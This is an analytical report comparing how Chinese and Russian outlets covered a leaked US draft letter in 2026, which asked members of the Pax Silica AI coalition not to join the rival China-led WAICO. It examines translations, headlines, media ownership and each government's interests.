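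The state news agency Xinhua carried the reply in several languages, and the versions differ on what the letter would forbid. The draft's rule covers initiatives that both duplicate Pax Silica and conflict with it. Xinhua's English version, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), mentions only duplication, which makes the rule sound like a ban on any duplicate organisation. The Chinese dispatch by Dong Xue and Sun Nan (2026) describes a narrower rule against "other mechanisms that conflict with the American initiatives" (in translation), and Xinhua's Russian service (2026) follows it. The difference probably came from hasty shortening, since the harsher version of the American demand went to English-language readers abroad and the milder one to readers at home.

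In the agency's English version, China also opposes "taking sides", which could be a criticism of countries that choose Washington. The ministry's own translation is "forcing countries to take sides", which criticises only whoever forces them. The Chinese verb, *gao*, is vague enough to allow either translation.

A more serious discrepancy concerned whether Washington had sent the letter. On Xinhua's own site, Dong and Sun report that the US "plans to write" to the signatories. In a copy of the same dispatch on the portal Sina, the US "has written" to them. The two versions differ by one character in Chinese. Xinhua may have corrected an early version after other sites had copied it. Either way, some Chinese readers were told that the US had already sent a letter that was still a draft.

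### What readers of Chinese learned

The first substantial report in Chinese came from Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, on the morning of 15 August. Guancha's headline (2026) translates as "Bullying: 'You must choose between Chinese and American AI'". The quoted words do not come from the letter or the official. The article itself is much more sober, and mostly translates the Reuters story, including its caveats about the draft. It also reports Kazakhstan's double membership and the alarm this had caused in Washington, which the English-language Global Times report and the China Daily editorial left out.

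Global Times covered the story in both Chinese and English. Huanqiu (2026), the paper's Chinese website, published a report by Tang Ya and Qi Xijia on 17 August. Qi also co-wrote the English report of 16 August. Both reports quote Hu Qimu.

| | English report | Chinese report (translated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim of Pax Silica | "consolidating Western dominance" over supply chains | Building a supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and AI infrastructure |
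| Main charge | A coercive and "futile geopolitical gamble" | "Technology bullying" |
| Hu Qimu's argument | American AI companies need China's industry to make money | A blockade would push China to depend less on Western technology |
| The other expert | Li Yong: the demand is doomed | Zhou Mi: the demand is irrational, and no country can balance AI development and safety alone |

The Chinese version is more neutral about Pax Silica than the English report and less certain that the plan will fail. In it, Hu says that splitting the industry would be hard to carry out and cost more, and that allies would be hard to win over. In an analysis missing from the English report, Zhou, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's research institute, calls Pax Silica the core framework, focused on security controls and supply chain barriers, and describes the AI Opportunity Statement as its softer packaging.

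Qi and Yin spoke to Hu on 16 August, and the Chinese quotations may well come from the same conversation. If so, the editors chose different parts of it for each audience. Foreign readers, some of whom run companies, read that China was too good a market to lose, while readers at home read that China could manage without the West. Hu could consistently believe both, but the second weakens the first, because a China that needs less Western technology also offers Western companies less business.

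Other Chinese-language outlets were harsher. In a commentary of 17 August whose headline translates as "Trump strikes hard", the news portal Phoenix (2026) accused Washington of drawing an "iron curtain" across the map of AI and blamed "Cold War thinking". It said the letter's core purpose was to forbid countries to cooperate with China on AI, which goes well beyond anything Reuters quoted. Phoenix also took the threat seriously, which is nearly the opposite of calling it "dead on arrival". It thought that some countries would probably slow their joint work with China on computing power, training and industrial projects, and that this would eventually create a divide that was hard to bridge.

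Zhi News (2026), the news brand of a Shenzhen broadcaster, condensed the story into a social media post with the hashtag "US forces 30-plus countries to pick sides between Chinese and American AI" (translated). It reported in the headline that Washington was writing to the 35 countries, but in the text that Washington planned to do so.

The best argument in the Chinese coverage appeared on 20 August in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. In a column whose headline translates as *Forcing Other Countries to Take Sides in AI Wins No Support*, Hu Dingkun (2026) recalled Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg's May interview with Singapore's Straits Times. Helberg had said that Pax Silica was not exclusive and that its signatories need not choose between the US and China. According to Hu, Helberg wanted to reassure Southeast Asian governments and attract them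 to the coalition. The letter would therefore break an assurance that Washington had used to recruit members.

This argument is much stronger than a general appeal to a right to choose. A group can set its own conditions for new members, but a government that joined after hearing that it need not choose has a specific grievance. Washington could reply that WAICO did not exist in May and that circumstances had changed. That would explain why it wanted a new rule, but not why countries that had relied on the old assurance should be worse off.

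Hu Dingkun also conceded that advanced American AI "has its attraction" (translated), but argued that developing countries do best by combining it with cheaper Chinese open-source technology. He cited Kazakhstan as a country in both groupings. According to a July report he cited from the Chilean think tank Athena Lab, Chile's membership in the coalition gives it priority access to American frontier AI in theory, but the country still depends on foreign technology and should consider alternatives outside the coalition, including Chinese open models.

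Chinese outlets' coverage for domestic readers differed from their English coverage, but it was not simply angrier. The usual word was "bullying" in Chinese and "coercion" in English, and the Phoenix commentary was as hostile as anything in the English coverage. But the Chinese coverage also mentioned Kazakhstan, reported Helberg's assurance and included an admission that American technology is attractive. The most confident forecasts of failure appeared in English, where the governments that Washington wanted to persuade could read them.

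### Themes from before and after the leak

Most of the coverage reused arguments already in circulation. On 23 July Hao Min (2026), a professor of international law at China Foreign Affairs University, criticised American "digital walls" in the Chinese edition of Global Times. She wrote that the question for poorer countries was which technology they could run and afford, rather than an either-or choice between American and Chinese AI. One of her examples was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It cost about $15 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model generates), and she put closed models at two to three times the price. Three weeks later, the Chinese phrase for an either-or choice, *er xuan yi*, became the standard headline for the letter.

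China Daily's *Walls and wiring* (2026), a guest column by Ferenc Banhidi, appeared on 10 August, four days before the leak. Its subheading contrasts an American "small yard with high fences" with China, which it says has opened its AI ecosystem to all. Banhidi compares AI with the telecommunications boom of 1998 to 2008. In his account, Ericsson and Nokia offered developing countries expensive landline systems, while Huawei and ZTE offered cheap mobile networks along with construction, training and loans from Chinese state banks. He calls OpenAI and Anthropic "the new Ericssons" and likens China's open-weight models to the cheap mobile networks.

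The history is shaky, because Ericsson and Nokia were also leading suppliers of mobile networks at the time. Huawei and ZTE offered lower prices and easier credit. The comparison is still useful, because Banhidi describes China's AI outreach as a business strategy that has won market share for nearly three decades. A China Daily editorial published six days later calls the same outreach an effort to make AI a global public good. Both can be true, but a seller's generosity is less dependable than a donor's because it lasts only while it is profitable.

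Cai Cuihong, an America specialist at Fudan University, was not sure that American pressure would backfire. Guancha published an interview with her on 12 August, which Fudan translated as *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai thought that further restrictions could strengthen a worldwide open-source ecosystem, the result she believed Washington feared most. But she said that a boost to China's own abilities was "not automatic". It would require simultaneous progress in basic research, industrial use and foreign markets, and if China only duplicated existing technology or made inferior substitutes, the pressure could entrench the gap. She also acknowledged that Chinese models still trailed the best American ones. The Global Times commentary, by contrast, treats the growth of a strong Chinese system as more or less inevitable.

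Chinese officials continued to speak of walls and curtains after the news about the letter had faded. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reported that Premier Li Qiang opposed the creation of a "digital iron curtain" when he opened the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated the phrase the same day. The Russian state news agency Sputnik relayed the speech in *China Opposes Creation of Digital Iron Curtain* (2026), and quoted Li as also opposing "the overgeneralization of the concept of national security". Sputnik's Chinese service (2026) had also relayed Lin Jian's reply in August.

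Li does not mention the letter or Pax Silica in either report. His phrase resembles Li Yong's "digital curtain" and the Global Times commentary's "political iron curtain", but Hao's July article had already made the complaint about inflated national security, so the letter need not have prompted it. The speech is better evidence that the theme had become official vocabulary at the highest level than that Beijing was still worried about the draft letter.

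### The reported limits on Chinese models

Nearly all of this coverage contrasts an open China with a closed America. But Reuters's story about the letter also reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading AI models, which complicates that contrast. The Next Web repeated this in a single sentence and took it as "a sign of how much leverage [Beijing] now thinks it holds". That is the journalist's interpretation, and Beijing could have had other motives, such as security.

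The effect of the limits would depend on their form. If they applied only to models that Chinese companies run on their own servers, foreigners could still download open-weight models. If they stopped companies from releasing the weights of their best new models, they would remove the main attraction of the Chinese offer. In either case, a government in Africa or Central Asia that has already downloaded a model could keep using it. But it is uncertain whether China's future models will be open, which matters to a country planning its digital infrastructure for the next ten years.

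The contrast also leaves out that Beijing blocks ChatGPT and Google's search engine at home, and that the AI Opportunity Statement commits the American side to open-source models too. China did have an advantage in capable models that anyone could download cheaply, but an advantage in one type of product at one time doesn't show that one country is open and the other closed.

China Daily, Huanqiu and Hu Dingkun do not mention the reported limits. Guancha also leaves them out, and its omission is the most telling because its report otherwise follows the Reuters story closely, even keeping the awkward detail that China dominates many critical minerals. Nobody asked Lin Jian about the limits at the briefings of 17 and 19 August, and he did not bring them up.

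Li Qiang's Wuzhen speech suggests how Beijing might defend such limits. According to Sputnik, he said that the faster technology develops, the more strictly governments should control its security, and that China respects every country's legitimate cybersecurity concerns. China could use that principle to justify withholding a powerful model without giving up its commitment to openness. But Washington could use it to justify withholding chips, and the two governments would then be arguing about whose security concerns are legitimate.

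## What did Vedomosti, CNews and other Russian outlets report?

Russian news sites picked up the Reuters story within hours, and most did little more than translate it. On 19 August, the day Lin Jian answered The Paper's question in Beijing, the business daily Vedomosti and CNews, a news site for the Russian IT industry, framed the story more broadly, with headlines about a divided world that did not mention a letter.

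### Two articles about a divided world

Vedomosti (2026) ran the headline "How a cold world war in artificial intelligence begins", with the one-sentence summary "The US and China may split the world into two technological camps" (both translated). "Cold world war" combines the usual Russian terms for a cold war and a world war, which suggests a conflict that few countries could stay out of.

The headline is about how a war begins, which implies that one is beginning, while the summary says only that a split may happen. The summary was closer to the evidence, since Reuters had reported an unsent draft about a non-binding coalition.

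Vedomosti wrote in its summary that the US and China would split the world together, while Chinese outlets blamed Washington alone. The Chinese version describes the letter more fairly, because nobody had reported a similar demand from Beijing. But Vedomosti's version better describes the wider rivalry, since China had also founded a competing organisation and used its minerals as a weapon in the tariff war.

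CNews (2026) jokes in its headline that "they are dividing humanity into two blocs" (translated) according to people's love for Chinese or American AI. The Russian verb has no subject, so the headline doesn't identify "they", but the opening paragraph names Washington. It says that Washington intends to tie cooperation on AI to states' foreign policy choices, and that countries taking part in both American and Chinese initiatives may come under American pressure. CNews therefore blames only the US government, while Vedomosti blames two governments.

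"Humanity" is an exaggeration, because fewer than half of the UN's 193 members belonged to either Pax Silica or WAICO in August, even if every EU country is counted separately.

CNews also reports a warning from experts, whom it does not name in the opening paragraph, that the American policy means a further division of supply chains, standards and access to advanced technology. The three parts of this warning are not equally strong:

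- Standards are the most direct case, because WAICO's aims include common approaches to them. A country that stayed out to please Washington would have no say in what WAICO drew up.
- Supply chains would divide further only if governments followed up a choice of coalition with different purchases, which the quoted parts of the letter do not require.
- Access to technology depends mostly on export controls, and Washington can tighten those whether or not a country belongs to Pax Silica. Expulsion could still cost a member any preferential access that came with its place.

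Two other Russian outlets treated the subject as a contest between blocs. On 17 August, Valery Ubodoev (2026) of the business news site BFM.ru asked in a headline whether the technology race was turning into a full-scale confrontation. According to the summary, the US controls supply chains while Beijing is focusing on developing the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The description of Beijing's focus comes from Xi Jinping, as noted in the summary. The claim about US control of supply chains leaves out China's control over many critical minerals.

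On 19 August the economist Valentin Katasonov (2026) published a comment on the Strategic Culture Foundation's website under a headline that translates as "AI has divided the world into two opposing blocs". Katasonov argues that the US and China are each gathering allies to win the AI race. Each country's allies are supposed to strengthen its AI industry and use only its technology. He likens this to the nuclear arms race and the two military alliances that formed during it, NATO in 1949 and the Warsaw Pact in 1955.

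The claim about exclusive use goes beyond the founding documents. The Pax Silica Declaration calls for trusted networks but does not require signatories to buy only American AI, and the Kazakh summary of the WAICO agreement contains no procurement commitments. Katasonov's subheading also wrongly sets Pax Silica against the World AI Conference, an event in Shanghai, instead of WAICO, the rival organisation.

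### "Ultimatum"

After its opening paragraph, CNews cites the American broadcaster CNBC as reporting that Washington is preparing to escalate its technological confrontation with Beijing and is giving dozens of countries a difficult choice. In the next sentence, CNews writes that the State Department is preparing an "ultimatum" (translated). SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity news site, used the same word in a headline 41 minutes later.

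On 17 August, two days before Vedomosti's article, The Next Web opened an article by saying that Washington was "preparing to hand its partners an ultimatum". Its headline also contained the phrase "AI cold war". Both expressions are obvious choices for a story like this, so the Russian journalists may not have borrowed them, but their use in Vedomosti and CNews does not prove a specifically Russian view of the letter.

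CNews wrote that the State Department "is preparing" an ultimatum, which allowed for the fact that the demand was not final and officials could still rewrite it. An ultimatum is a final demand backed by a threat, usually with a deadline. The draft letter contains a demand, and Reuters understood the penalty to be exclusion from Pax Silica, but the known passages set no deadline.

How well "ultimatum" fits also depends on who receives the letter. The word exaggerates only slightly for Kazakhstan's government, which would have had to give up one of its two memberships, but it fits Japan less well because Japan had nothing to give up.

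### Draft or demand?

The shorter Russian reports show more clearly how the letter's status changed in retelling. The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) published its report at 01:04 Moscow time on 15 August, when it was still the 14th in Washington. Vesti.ru (2026), the news site of the state broadcaster VGTRK, published a piece by Maxim Aleshin 46 minutes later. The tabloid site Life.ru (2026) and the weekly Argumenti Nedeli (2026) published their own versions later that day. The technology site iXBT ran an article by Darth Sahara (2026), evidently a pseudonym, on 16 August, and SecurityLab published a report by Alexander Antipov (2026) on 19 August.

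| Outlet | From the headline (translated) | The letter's status in the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RIA Novosti | Washington "will demand" a choice | A draft. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change |
| Vesti.ru | The White House "is going to demand" a choice | A draft that "will be sent" to 35 countries |
| Life.ru | The US "wants to force" 35 countries to choose | A draft, with the date of sending and final wording unknown |
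| Argumenti Nedeli | The US "demands" a choice | A draft. The US "is preparing to tell" countries |
| iXBT | The US "demands" a choice | An undated draft that Washington might change or never send |
| SecurityLab | 35 countries "will receive" a letter "with an ultimatum" | An undated draft that may still change |

All six articles call the letter a draft, but none of the headlines do. Two headlines put the demand in the present tense, as though Washington had already made it. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought the policy was settled, although the articles in RIA Novosti, Life.ru, iXBT and SecurityLab showed that it was not.

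The headline and text differ most at Life.ru. The headline says Washington wants to coerce countries, but the text describes the letter as containing an "appeal" and says countries are "invited" to choose deliberately (both translated). Of the six outlets, only Life.ru and RIA Novosti reported that the State Department had declined to comment on the purportedly leaked document.

Vesti.ru is the only outlet whose text is as definite as its headline. Aleshin wrote that the letter "will be sent" and left out everything in the Reuters story that made this uncertain. He also described all 35 addressees as participants in Pax Silica, although some had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement.

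Vesti.ru's headline names the White House, although the article under it correctly names the State Department. An editor looking for a synonym probably replaced RIA Novosti's "Washington", because the Russian wording after the verb is identical. The substitution changes the meaning, since "Washington" can refer to any part of the American government, while "the White House" implies that the president or his staff had adopted a plan that might still have been under discussion within a department.

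Argumenti Nedeli wrote in its headline that countries must choose between American and Chinese AI "platforms", which sounds like a ban on using Chinese models. The draft's rule concerns only membership of coalitions. The broader reading may have come from the anonymous official's remarks about technology ecosystems, but the weekly presented that reading as the American demand itself.

### The rule in translation

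The draft has a rule on "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Russian journalists could translate "expectations" in three ways, and the choice affects what the translated rule forbids.

RIA Novosti used the literal translation, *ozhidaniya* ("expectations"), which is as vague in Russian as in English. iXBT wrote *trebovaniya* ("requirements"), as did Life.ru in a paraphrase. That wording makes the rule narrowest, because it covers only what WAICO formally asks of its members. Argumenti Nedeli wrote *tseli* ("goals"), which makes the rule much broader. China's goals for WAICO differed from Washington's for Pax Silica, so under this wording WAICO membership alone could fall under the rule.

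SecurityLab omitted the condition. Antipov wrote that Washington wanted partners to understand that they could not take part in both the American system and the competing Chinese one. This fairly summarizes what the official told Reuters, but readers could not tell from it that the letter itself was more qualified.

Argumenti Nedeli's source may explain its looser wording. The weekly credits the report to the Telegram channel Zauglom, so its article is probably a rewrite of a Telegram post about Reuters' story on the letter, and its errors aren't necessarily deliberate.

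iXBT's article shows the same process at work in a more careful text. It gives The Next Web as its source, and given the date, Darth Sahara probably used Stanciuc (2026), *Pax Silica*, the site's report of 15 August. The iXBT article repeats the site's claim that the list of the 35 addressees is unpublished, which had been wrong since June. The mistake passed from an English-language site to a Russian one in about a day, with no political motive needed to explain it.

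### What was Russian about the coverage?

All the facts about the letter in these articles come from Reuters, either directly or through CNBC, The Next Web or Telegram. CNBC often republishes Reuters stories, so CNews may also have worked from Martina's text. None of the six shorter reports contains an interview about the letter or a response from a Russian official.

Russian journalists chose which parts of the story to keep, and they handled one sentence in three different ways. That sentence, about starving China of resources, is Reuters's own account of American motives. Argumenti Nedeli credited it to Reuters. Vesti.ru presented it as a long quotation from "the material", which is a Russian journalists' term for a news article, but a hurried reader could think it meant the leaked document. SecurityLab stated it as fact, without a source, and widened it to cover China's access to raw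 materials, technology and international partners.

The Russian state outlet Vesti.ru ended its report with the only comment in the six reports that did not come from the Reuters story. It reused a remark by Gao Zhikai, vice-president of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, that China, unlike Washington, wanted AI for peaceful purposes and not for war and conquest. Vesti.ru had published the remark on 21 June, almost eight weeks before the leak and four days before the 35 countries signed the AI statement. The remark was not about coalitions, and its claim is doubtful because the Chinese military is developing AI too.

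SecurityLab added the subheading "Beijing's open models against Washington's closed club" (translated). "Closed" is a questionable word for a coalition that had more than tripled its membership in eight months. Antipov also left out the limits that Beijing was considering on foreign access to its models, and his figure of 29 members for WAICO was already out of date.

Darth Sahara included those limits and China's use of minerals as leverage, both of which Global Times had omitted. The iXBT article adds that companies as well as governments disagree over open models, with Nvidia and several other large firms supporting them this year and OpenAI and Anthropic taking a different position. It is the most balanced of the six reports, though its headline is no calmer than the others.

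None of the six reports mentions that Russia had signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai a month earlier, which a Russian reader might have wanted to know. iXBT and SecurityLab discuss Kazakhstan's membership in both groups at some length but do not mention that Russia belongs to one of them. The letter did not apply to Russia, which was not among the 35, and Reuters had written for an international audience, so a journalist translating the story quickly could easily have failed to add Russia's membership.

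Russian specialists had been discussing the division of AI before the leak. In April, the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow economics institute, published *The Technological Rivalry Between the U.S. and China Is Exacerbating Global Fragmentation* (2026), in which Olga Ponomareva described two poles of technological development, centred on the US and China. Like Vedomosti, she attributed this split to both countries' policies. She also saw Russia turning towards the Chinese ecosystem while developing some AI and software of its own.

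AI Centre MGIMO's *Digital economy* (2026), a June policy brief from a Moscow university, was closer to the Chinese view. It describes Pax Silica as an attempt to secure an American monopoly in AI and displace China, and calls the means "dubious". This is the nearest Russian equivalent to Global Times's forecast of failure, though it is much more cautious and was published about two months before the letter.

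### The frame

Comparing the longer articles on Entman's four functions shows how they differ and how little any of them offers as a solution. The entries for Vedomosti and CNews are based on their headlines and opening lines.

| Function | Vedomosti | CNews | Antipov in SecurityLab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | The world may split into two technological camps | Countries in both groupings face pressure, and the technology industry divides further | Countries have to choose between Washington and Beijing |
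| Cause | The US and China | Washington, by tying AI cooperation to foreign policy | Growing US-Chinese competition, and Washington's wish to limit China's access to resources |
| Judgement | Implied by the word "war" | Implied by "ultimatum" and "pressure" | Implied by "ultimatum" and "closed club" |
| Remedy | None | None | None; the closest thing is the Chinese embassy's objection to politicising technology |

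The Russian outlets expressed their judgements through word choice, mostly leaving readers to infer disapproval from a noun, while China Daily told Washington outright to stop coercing other countries. This makes the Russian articles look more like neutral news and their judgements harder to dispute, because the articles don't argue for them.

The Russian coverage offers no remedy, and it also differs from Global Times on what will happen. Global Times expects the American plan to collapse, so governments can wait. Vedomosti, CNews and Katasonov all treat the division as real or likely, but on the same day they disagreed about how far it had gone. Vedomosti's summary said it may happen, CNews's headline said it was happening, and Katasonov's headline said it had already happened. Only Vedomosti's wording was justified, because the letter had not been sent and Kazakhstan was still in both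 groupings.

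## Why did the Chinese and Russian versions differ?

The Communist Party owns the Chinese newspapers that predicted failure. In Russia, a private newspaper printed the most dramatic headline, while the state broadcaster's website mostly retold Reuters. Ownership may therefore explain a good deal about the Chinese coverage but much less about the Russian.

### Who owns the outlets?

People's Daily is the official newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and it publishes Global Times. China Daily belongs to the Party's Publicity Department, which oversees the country's media. In 2020 the US State Department classed the American operations of all three as foreign missions, saying the Chinese government owned or effectively controlled them. The State Department also drafted the letter, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese newspapers, but Beijing doesn't hide the ownership.

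The claim that officials told these newspapers what to write about the letter is only an inference, and a single instruction would probably have produced more agreement. Global Times declared the policy dead, China Daily expected it to do damage, and the Foreign Ministry made no forecast. People's Daily Online republished the Global Times commentary, which suggests that its editors were content with the argument but does not suggest that anyone above them had ordered it.

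The Russian outlet Vesti.ru belongs to VGTRK, which the state wholly owns, and RIA Novosti is also a state agency. Life.ru discloses that it receives financial support from Russia's digital ministry. That doesn't show that the ministry controls individual articles, and Life.ru kept more of Reuters's caveats than Vesti.ru did.

Vedomosti is private, but its independence is in doubt. The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal helped found it in 1999 and sold their stakes in 2015, after Russia limited foreign ownership of media. In May 2020, Vedomosti's own journalists and three other Russian outlets reported that the state oil company Rosneft had gained leverage over the paper through its debts. The publisher Ivan Eremin bought the paper that year, and several senior editors resigned, accusing the new editor-in-chief of censorship. This is evidence of state influence in 2020, but it doesn't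 show that anyone in government shaped an article about AI six years later.

CNews is a trade publication that was for years part of the private media group RBC. It also runs conferences, industry awards and a marketplace for IT services, so its business depends on companies that buy and sell technology in Russia. Private Russian outlets have worked under strict censorship laws since March 2022, but those laws mainly protect the official account of the war in Ukraine. An editor could therefore have criticised or defended the American letter without much legal risk.

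Katasonov's publisher, the Strategic Culture Foundation, is hard to place in either group. It presents itself as private, but the US Treasury sanctioned it in 2021, alleging that Russia's foreign intelligence service directed it.

### What did each government stand to gain?

China leads WAICO and wanted more members. Two months before WAICO's founding, *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, described Beijing's AI diplomacy as shifting its focus from infrastructure and technical standards to the norms and institutions of AI governance. A governance institution gains authority from its members, especially those with close ties to the United States. Kazakhstan's signature was more useful to Beijing in this respect than Belarus's.

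China's message to those countries predated the letter. The Next Web traces China's emphasis on sovereignty to its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which it asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying AI abroad. By August 2026, an organisation was backing the idea, and China could contrast it with an American initiative.

Making countries choose one side would also hurt China more than the US. A country that left Pax Silica could lose shared investment and perhaps easier access to advanced chips, while one that left WAICO could still download Chinese models. Many governments would therefore find WAICO easier to give up, so Beijing was better off if they could belong to both.

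China Economic Review's *TAKEAWAY* (2026), a short comment in an English-language business publication, noted that China was not known to have given potential partners a similar ultimatum. This may reflect a sincere commitment to openness, but a government that would lose members by issuing an ultimatum would probably also avoid one.

Russia's interests are less clear. It signed the WAICO agreement but leads neither grouping. The US and its allies have barred exports of advanced chips to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, Pomozova and Litvak (2025) describe shortages of personnel, software, hardware and computing power in Russia. They cite a 2023 index that ranked Russia 19th in the world for AI infrastructure and 39th for research. They write that observers used to include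 Russia and the EU in the "AI race" but now mention only the US and China.

If the technology world split into American and Chinese sides, Russia would be hurt less than most countries, because it has already lost official access to American technology. Other countries might even join it on the Chinese side. But a deeper split would also make Russia more dependent on China, with no alternative supplier to strengthen its bargaining position.

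Moscow had a more direct stake in what Kazakhstan chose. Traders have moved sanctioned electronics into Russia through Kazakhstan since 2022, and Washington wants Pax Silica members to cooperate on export controls. If Kazakhstan gave up WAICO and did cooperate, Russia could lose a supply route. None of the shorter Russian reports mentioned this, although it would have been the most obvious way to connect the letter to Russia.

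These interests conflict, so Russian newspapers had no obvious line on the letter to follow. Beijing's interest was simpler. It wanted the addressees to ignore the demand.

### Russian views of Pax Silica before the leak

Two Russian publications had already criticised the coalition in June. One was the policy brief by AI Centre MGIMO, part of the Foreign Ministry's university, which trains Russia's diplomats. The brief calls the tools for achieving an American monopoly "dubious".

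"Dubious" could mean illegitimate or unlikely to work. The centre introduces the remark with "however", right after describing the American goal, which suggests that it doubts the tools will work.

The charge of monopoly is less convincing. Companies in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make essential parts of the AI supply chain, and Washington needs their cooperation because it doesn't control that chain alone. If Pax Silica succeeded completely, the result would look more like a cartel, in which several countries could jointly refuse to supply an outsider. That might be just as bad for China or Russia, but the members would have to keep agreeing. A monopoly in models would be even harder to achieve while capable Chinese models are free to download.

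The news site RuNews24 (2026) was blunter in a 25 June article whose headline translates as "Neural networks against Russia: sitting it out with popcorn won't work. How America is creating a 'digital empire'". The EU's accession prompted the article, and the summary describes a State Department project that had already united about twenty countries.

"Empire" is a poor description of a non-binding declaration that governments asked to join. The August letter makes the word fit somewhat better, because a rule against joining other organisations is closer to how a dominant power treats its dependants. But the penalty Reuters reported was exclusion, and empires have more often punished members for leaving.

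With its reference to popcorn, RuNews24 was warning Russians who hoped to watch the US and China fight over AI from a safe distance. It presented Russia as a target, whereas the Russian reports on the letter in August barely mentioned the country.

### Russian doubts about two camps

Other Russian writers rejected the idea that the world must divide between Washington and Beijing. In *Artificial Intelligence and New Geopolitics*, an article in a journal of the Financial University in Moscow, Ilyinsky (2026) argues that Russia, India and Brazil don't have to choose. Ilyinsky says they can develop "sovereign approaches" and form new partnerships, which would make the AI order multipolar. Ilyinsky also thinks American export controls have pushed China to innovate faster and may undermine their own purpose. Global Times later applied the same argument to the letter.

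Ilyinsky's conclusion depends on these countries being able to build or buy what they need outside both ecosystems. Russia's shortage of chips makes that difficult. A country that needs hardware from one side to train competitive models gains little from the freedom to choose neither.

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, France, India and Japan, signed a declaration on open and ethical AI, while the US and the UK refused. Afterward, Andrey Kortunov, a Moscow foreign policy expert, called the two-camp picture "simplistic" and possibly misleading. He concluded that the real divide was between the "Anglo-Saxon world" and everyone else, including the EU.

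That division did not last long, as Japan and the EU had both joined the American coalition by the summer of 2026. But the two documents cover different matters, and a government can agree with China on ethical principles while working with the US on chips. Kortunov's example still shows that the camps change with the subject, even if he divided them wrongly. Global Times, a Chinese paper, first published his article, so it had already carried a Russian argument against the picture that later appeared in Russian headlines.

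Pomozova and Litvak look for a role for Russia in AI ethics, where a shortage of chips matters less. They suggest countries with similar values could form "ethical coalitions" with joint codes of conduct. WAICO could host such a code, though China would probably have more say in it than Russia.

"Cognitive monopoly" (translated title), an article by Dmitry Migunov (2026) published in the newspaper Izvestia on 5 July, instead described a world AI market divided between the US and China. According to its summary, hardly anyone else will catch up. In this view, the two powers are more like companies that dominate a market than enemies recruiting allies, and everyone else has to adapt to both. *Intelligence in Service* (2026, translated title), a September column in Vedomosti, started from a similar premise and concluded that Russia gains more from putting AI to use than from racing to build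 models.

Izvestia returned to the subject on 27 September with an article by Ksenia Makushnikova (2026). According to its summary, Beijing and Washington were trying to agree on ways to control AI jointly. Rivals can negotiate and remain rivals, as the US and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. But the two powers might settle the rules together and leave third countries out, a risk that the August headlines did not mention.

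### The main pieces compared

The table compares the main Chinese and Russian pieces on Entman's four functions and on their predictions. The entries for Vedomosti, CNews and Katasonov come from their headlines, summaries and opening passages.

| Piece | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy | Predicted outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and Yin, Global Times report | A forced choice that may split AI | American anxiety about China | Coercive and selfish | Multipolarity and Chinese cooperation programmes | The demand fails |
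| Global Times commentary | A bid to push China out of the race | Zero-sum thinking | Self-defeating | Hedging, then cooperation | The policy fails and a China-led system grows |
| China Daily editorial | New walls between countries | Washington's wish to stay dominant | Hegemonic and harmful | Inclusive governance, with a central UN role | Damage to AI, and an isolated US if it persists |
| Vedomosti | A world in two camps | The US and China | Implied by "war" | None | A split is possible |
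| CNews | Pressure on countries in both groupings | Washington | Implied by "ultimatum" | None | Further division of the industry |
| Vesti.ru | Countries must choose | Washington's wish to deprive China of resources | Implied by a Chinese expert's contrast between peaceful China and the US | None | Washington sends the letter |
| Katasonov | Two opposing blocs | Both powers gathering allies | Implied by the arms race comparison | None | The split has already happened |

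The Chinese pieces all blame Washington alone and propose a remedy, while the Russian pieces disagree about who is to blame and propose none.

### Which explanation fits best?

State interest is a good explanation for what the Chinese newspapers left out, such as the limits Beijing was considering on foreign access to its models. Global Times was also promoting Chinese policy before it could have reacted to the leak. On 14 August it issued *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) through PR Newswire, which distributes press releases to media abroad, and built the text around Xi Jinping's July speech.

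Even the wording overlaps with the official line. Li Yong told Global Times that American tactics "stifle global AI advancement", and the Chinese embassy told Reuters that they would "stifle global AI advances". The resemblance may only mean that both used stock phrases.

People without Beijing's interests also disliked the plan. China Economic Review called it "something of a gamble" that might send partners towards China, and Bremmer, speaking for GZERO Media, doubted that Washington should force a choice. State interest therefore explains Global Times's certainty and omissions better than it explains the paper's basic objection.

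This explanation works less well for Russia. If the Russian state had wanted to make the letter look alarming, it would probably have started with its own broadcaster, but the broadcaster's site, Vesti.ru, published a short summary of the Reuters report with one friendly remark about China. The word "ultimatum" isn't evidence of a Russian agenda either, because the technology site dev.ua in Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, also used it in the headline of *Either the US or China*.

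The Russian-language site Vesti.UZ (2026), which covers Uzbekistan and its neighbours and is unconnected to Vesti.ru, is another case that is hard to explain. Uzbekistan signed the WAICO agreement, so its government had reason to want room for manoeuvre between the powers. But Vesti.UZ concluded on 19 August that no such room was left in AI, because a country that picks one ecosystem ties itself to its equipment, software and suppliers. The site's own example of Kazakhstan, which still belonged to both groupings, counts against this conclusion.

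The type of article explains much of the remaining difference, because editorials, unlike news summaries, are supposed to judge and recommend. Two of the three Chinese pieces in the table are opinion and the third relies on expert quotations, while most of the Russian pieces are news. Guancha's Chinese-language news report, which mostly translates Reuters under an angry headline, has more in common with RIA Novosti's report than with the Global Times commentary. Article type does not explain the forecast of failure, however, because the Phoenix commentary was also Chinese opinion and took the American threat seriously.

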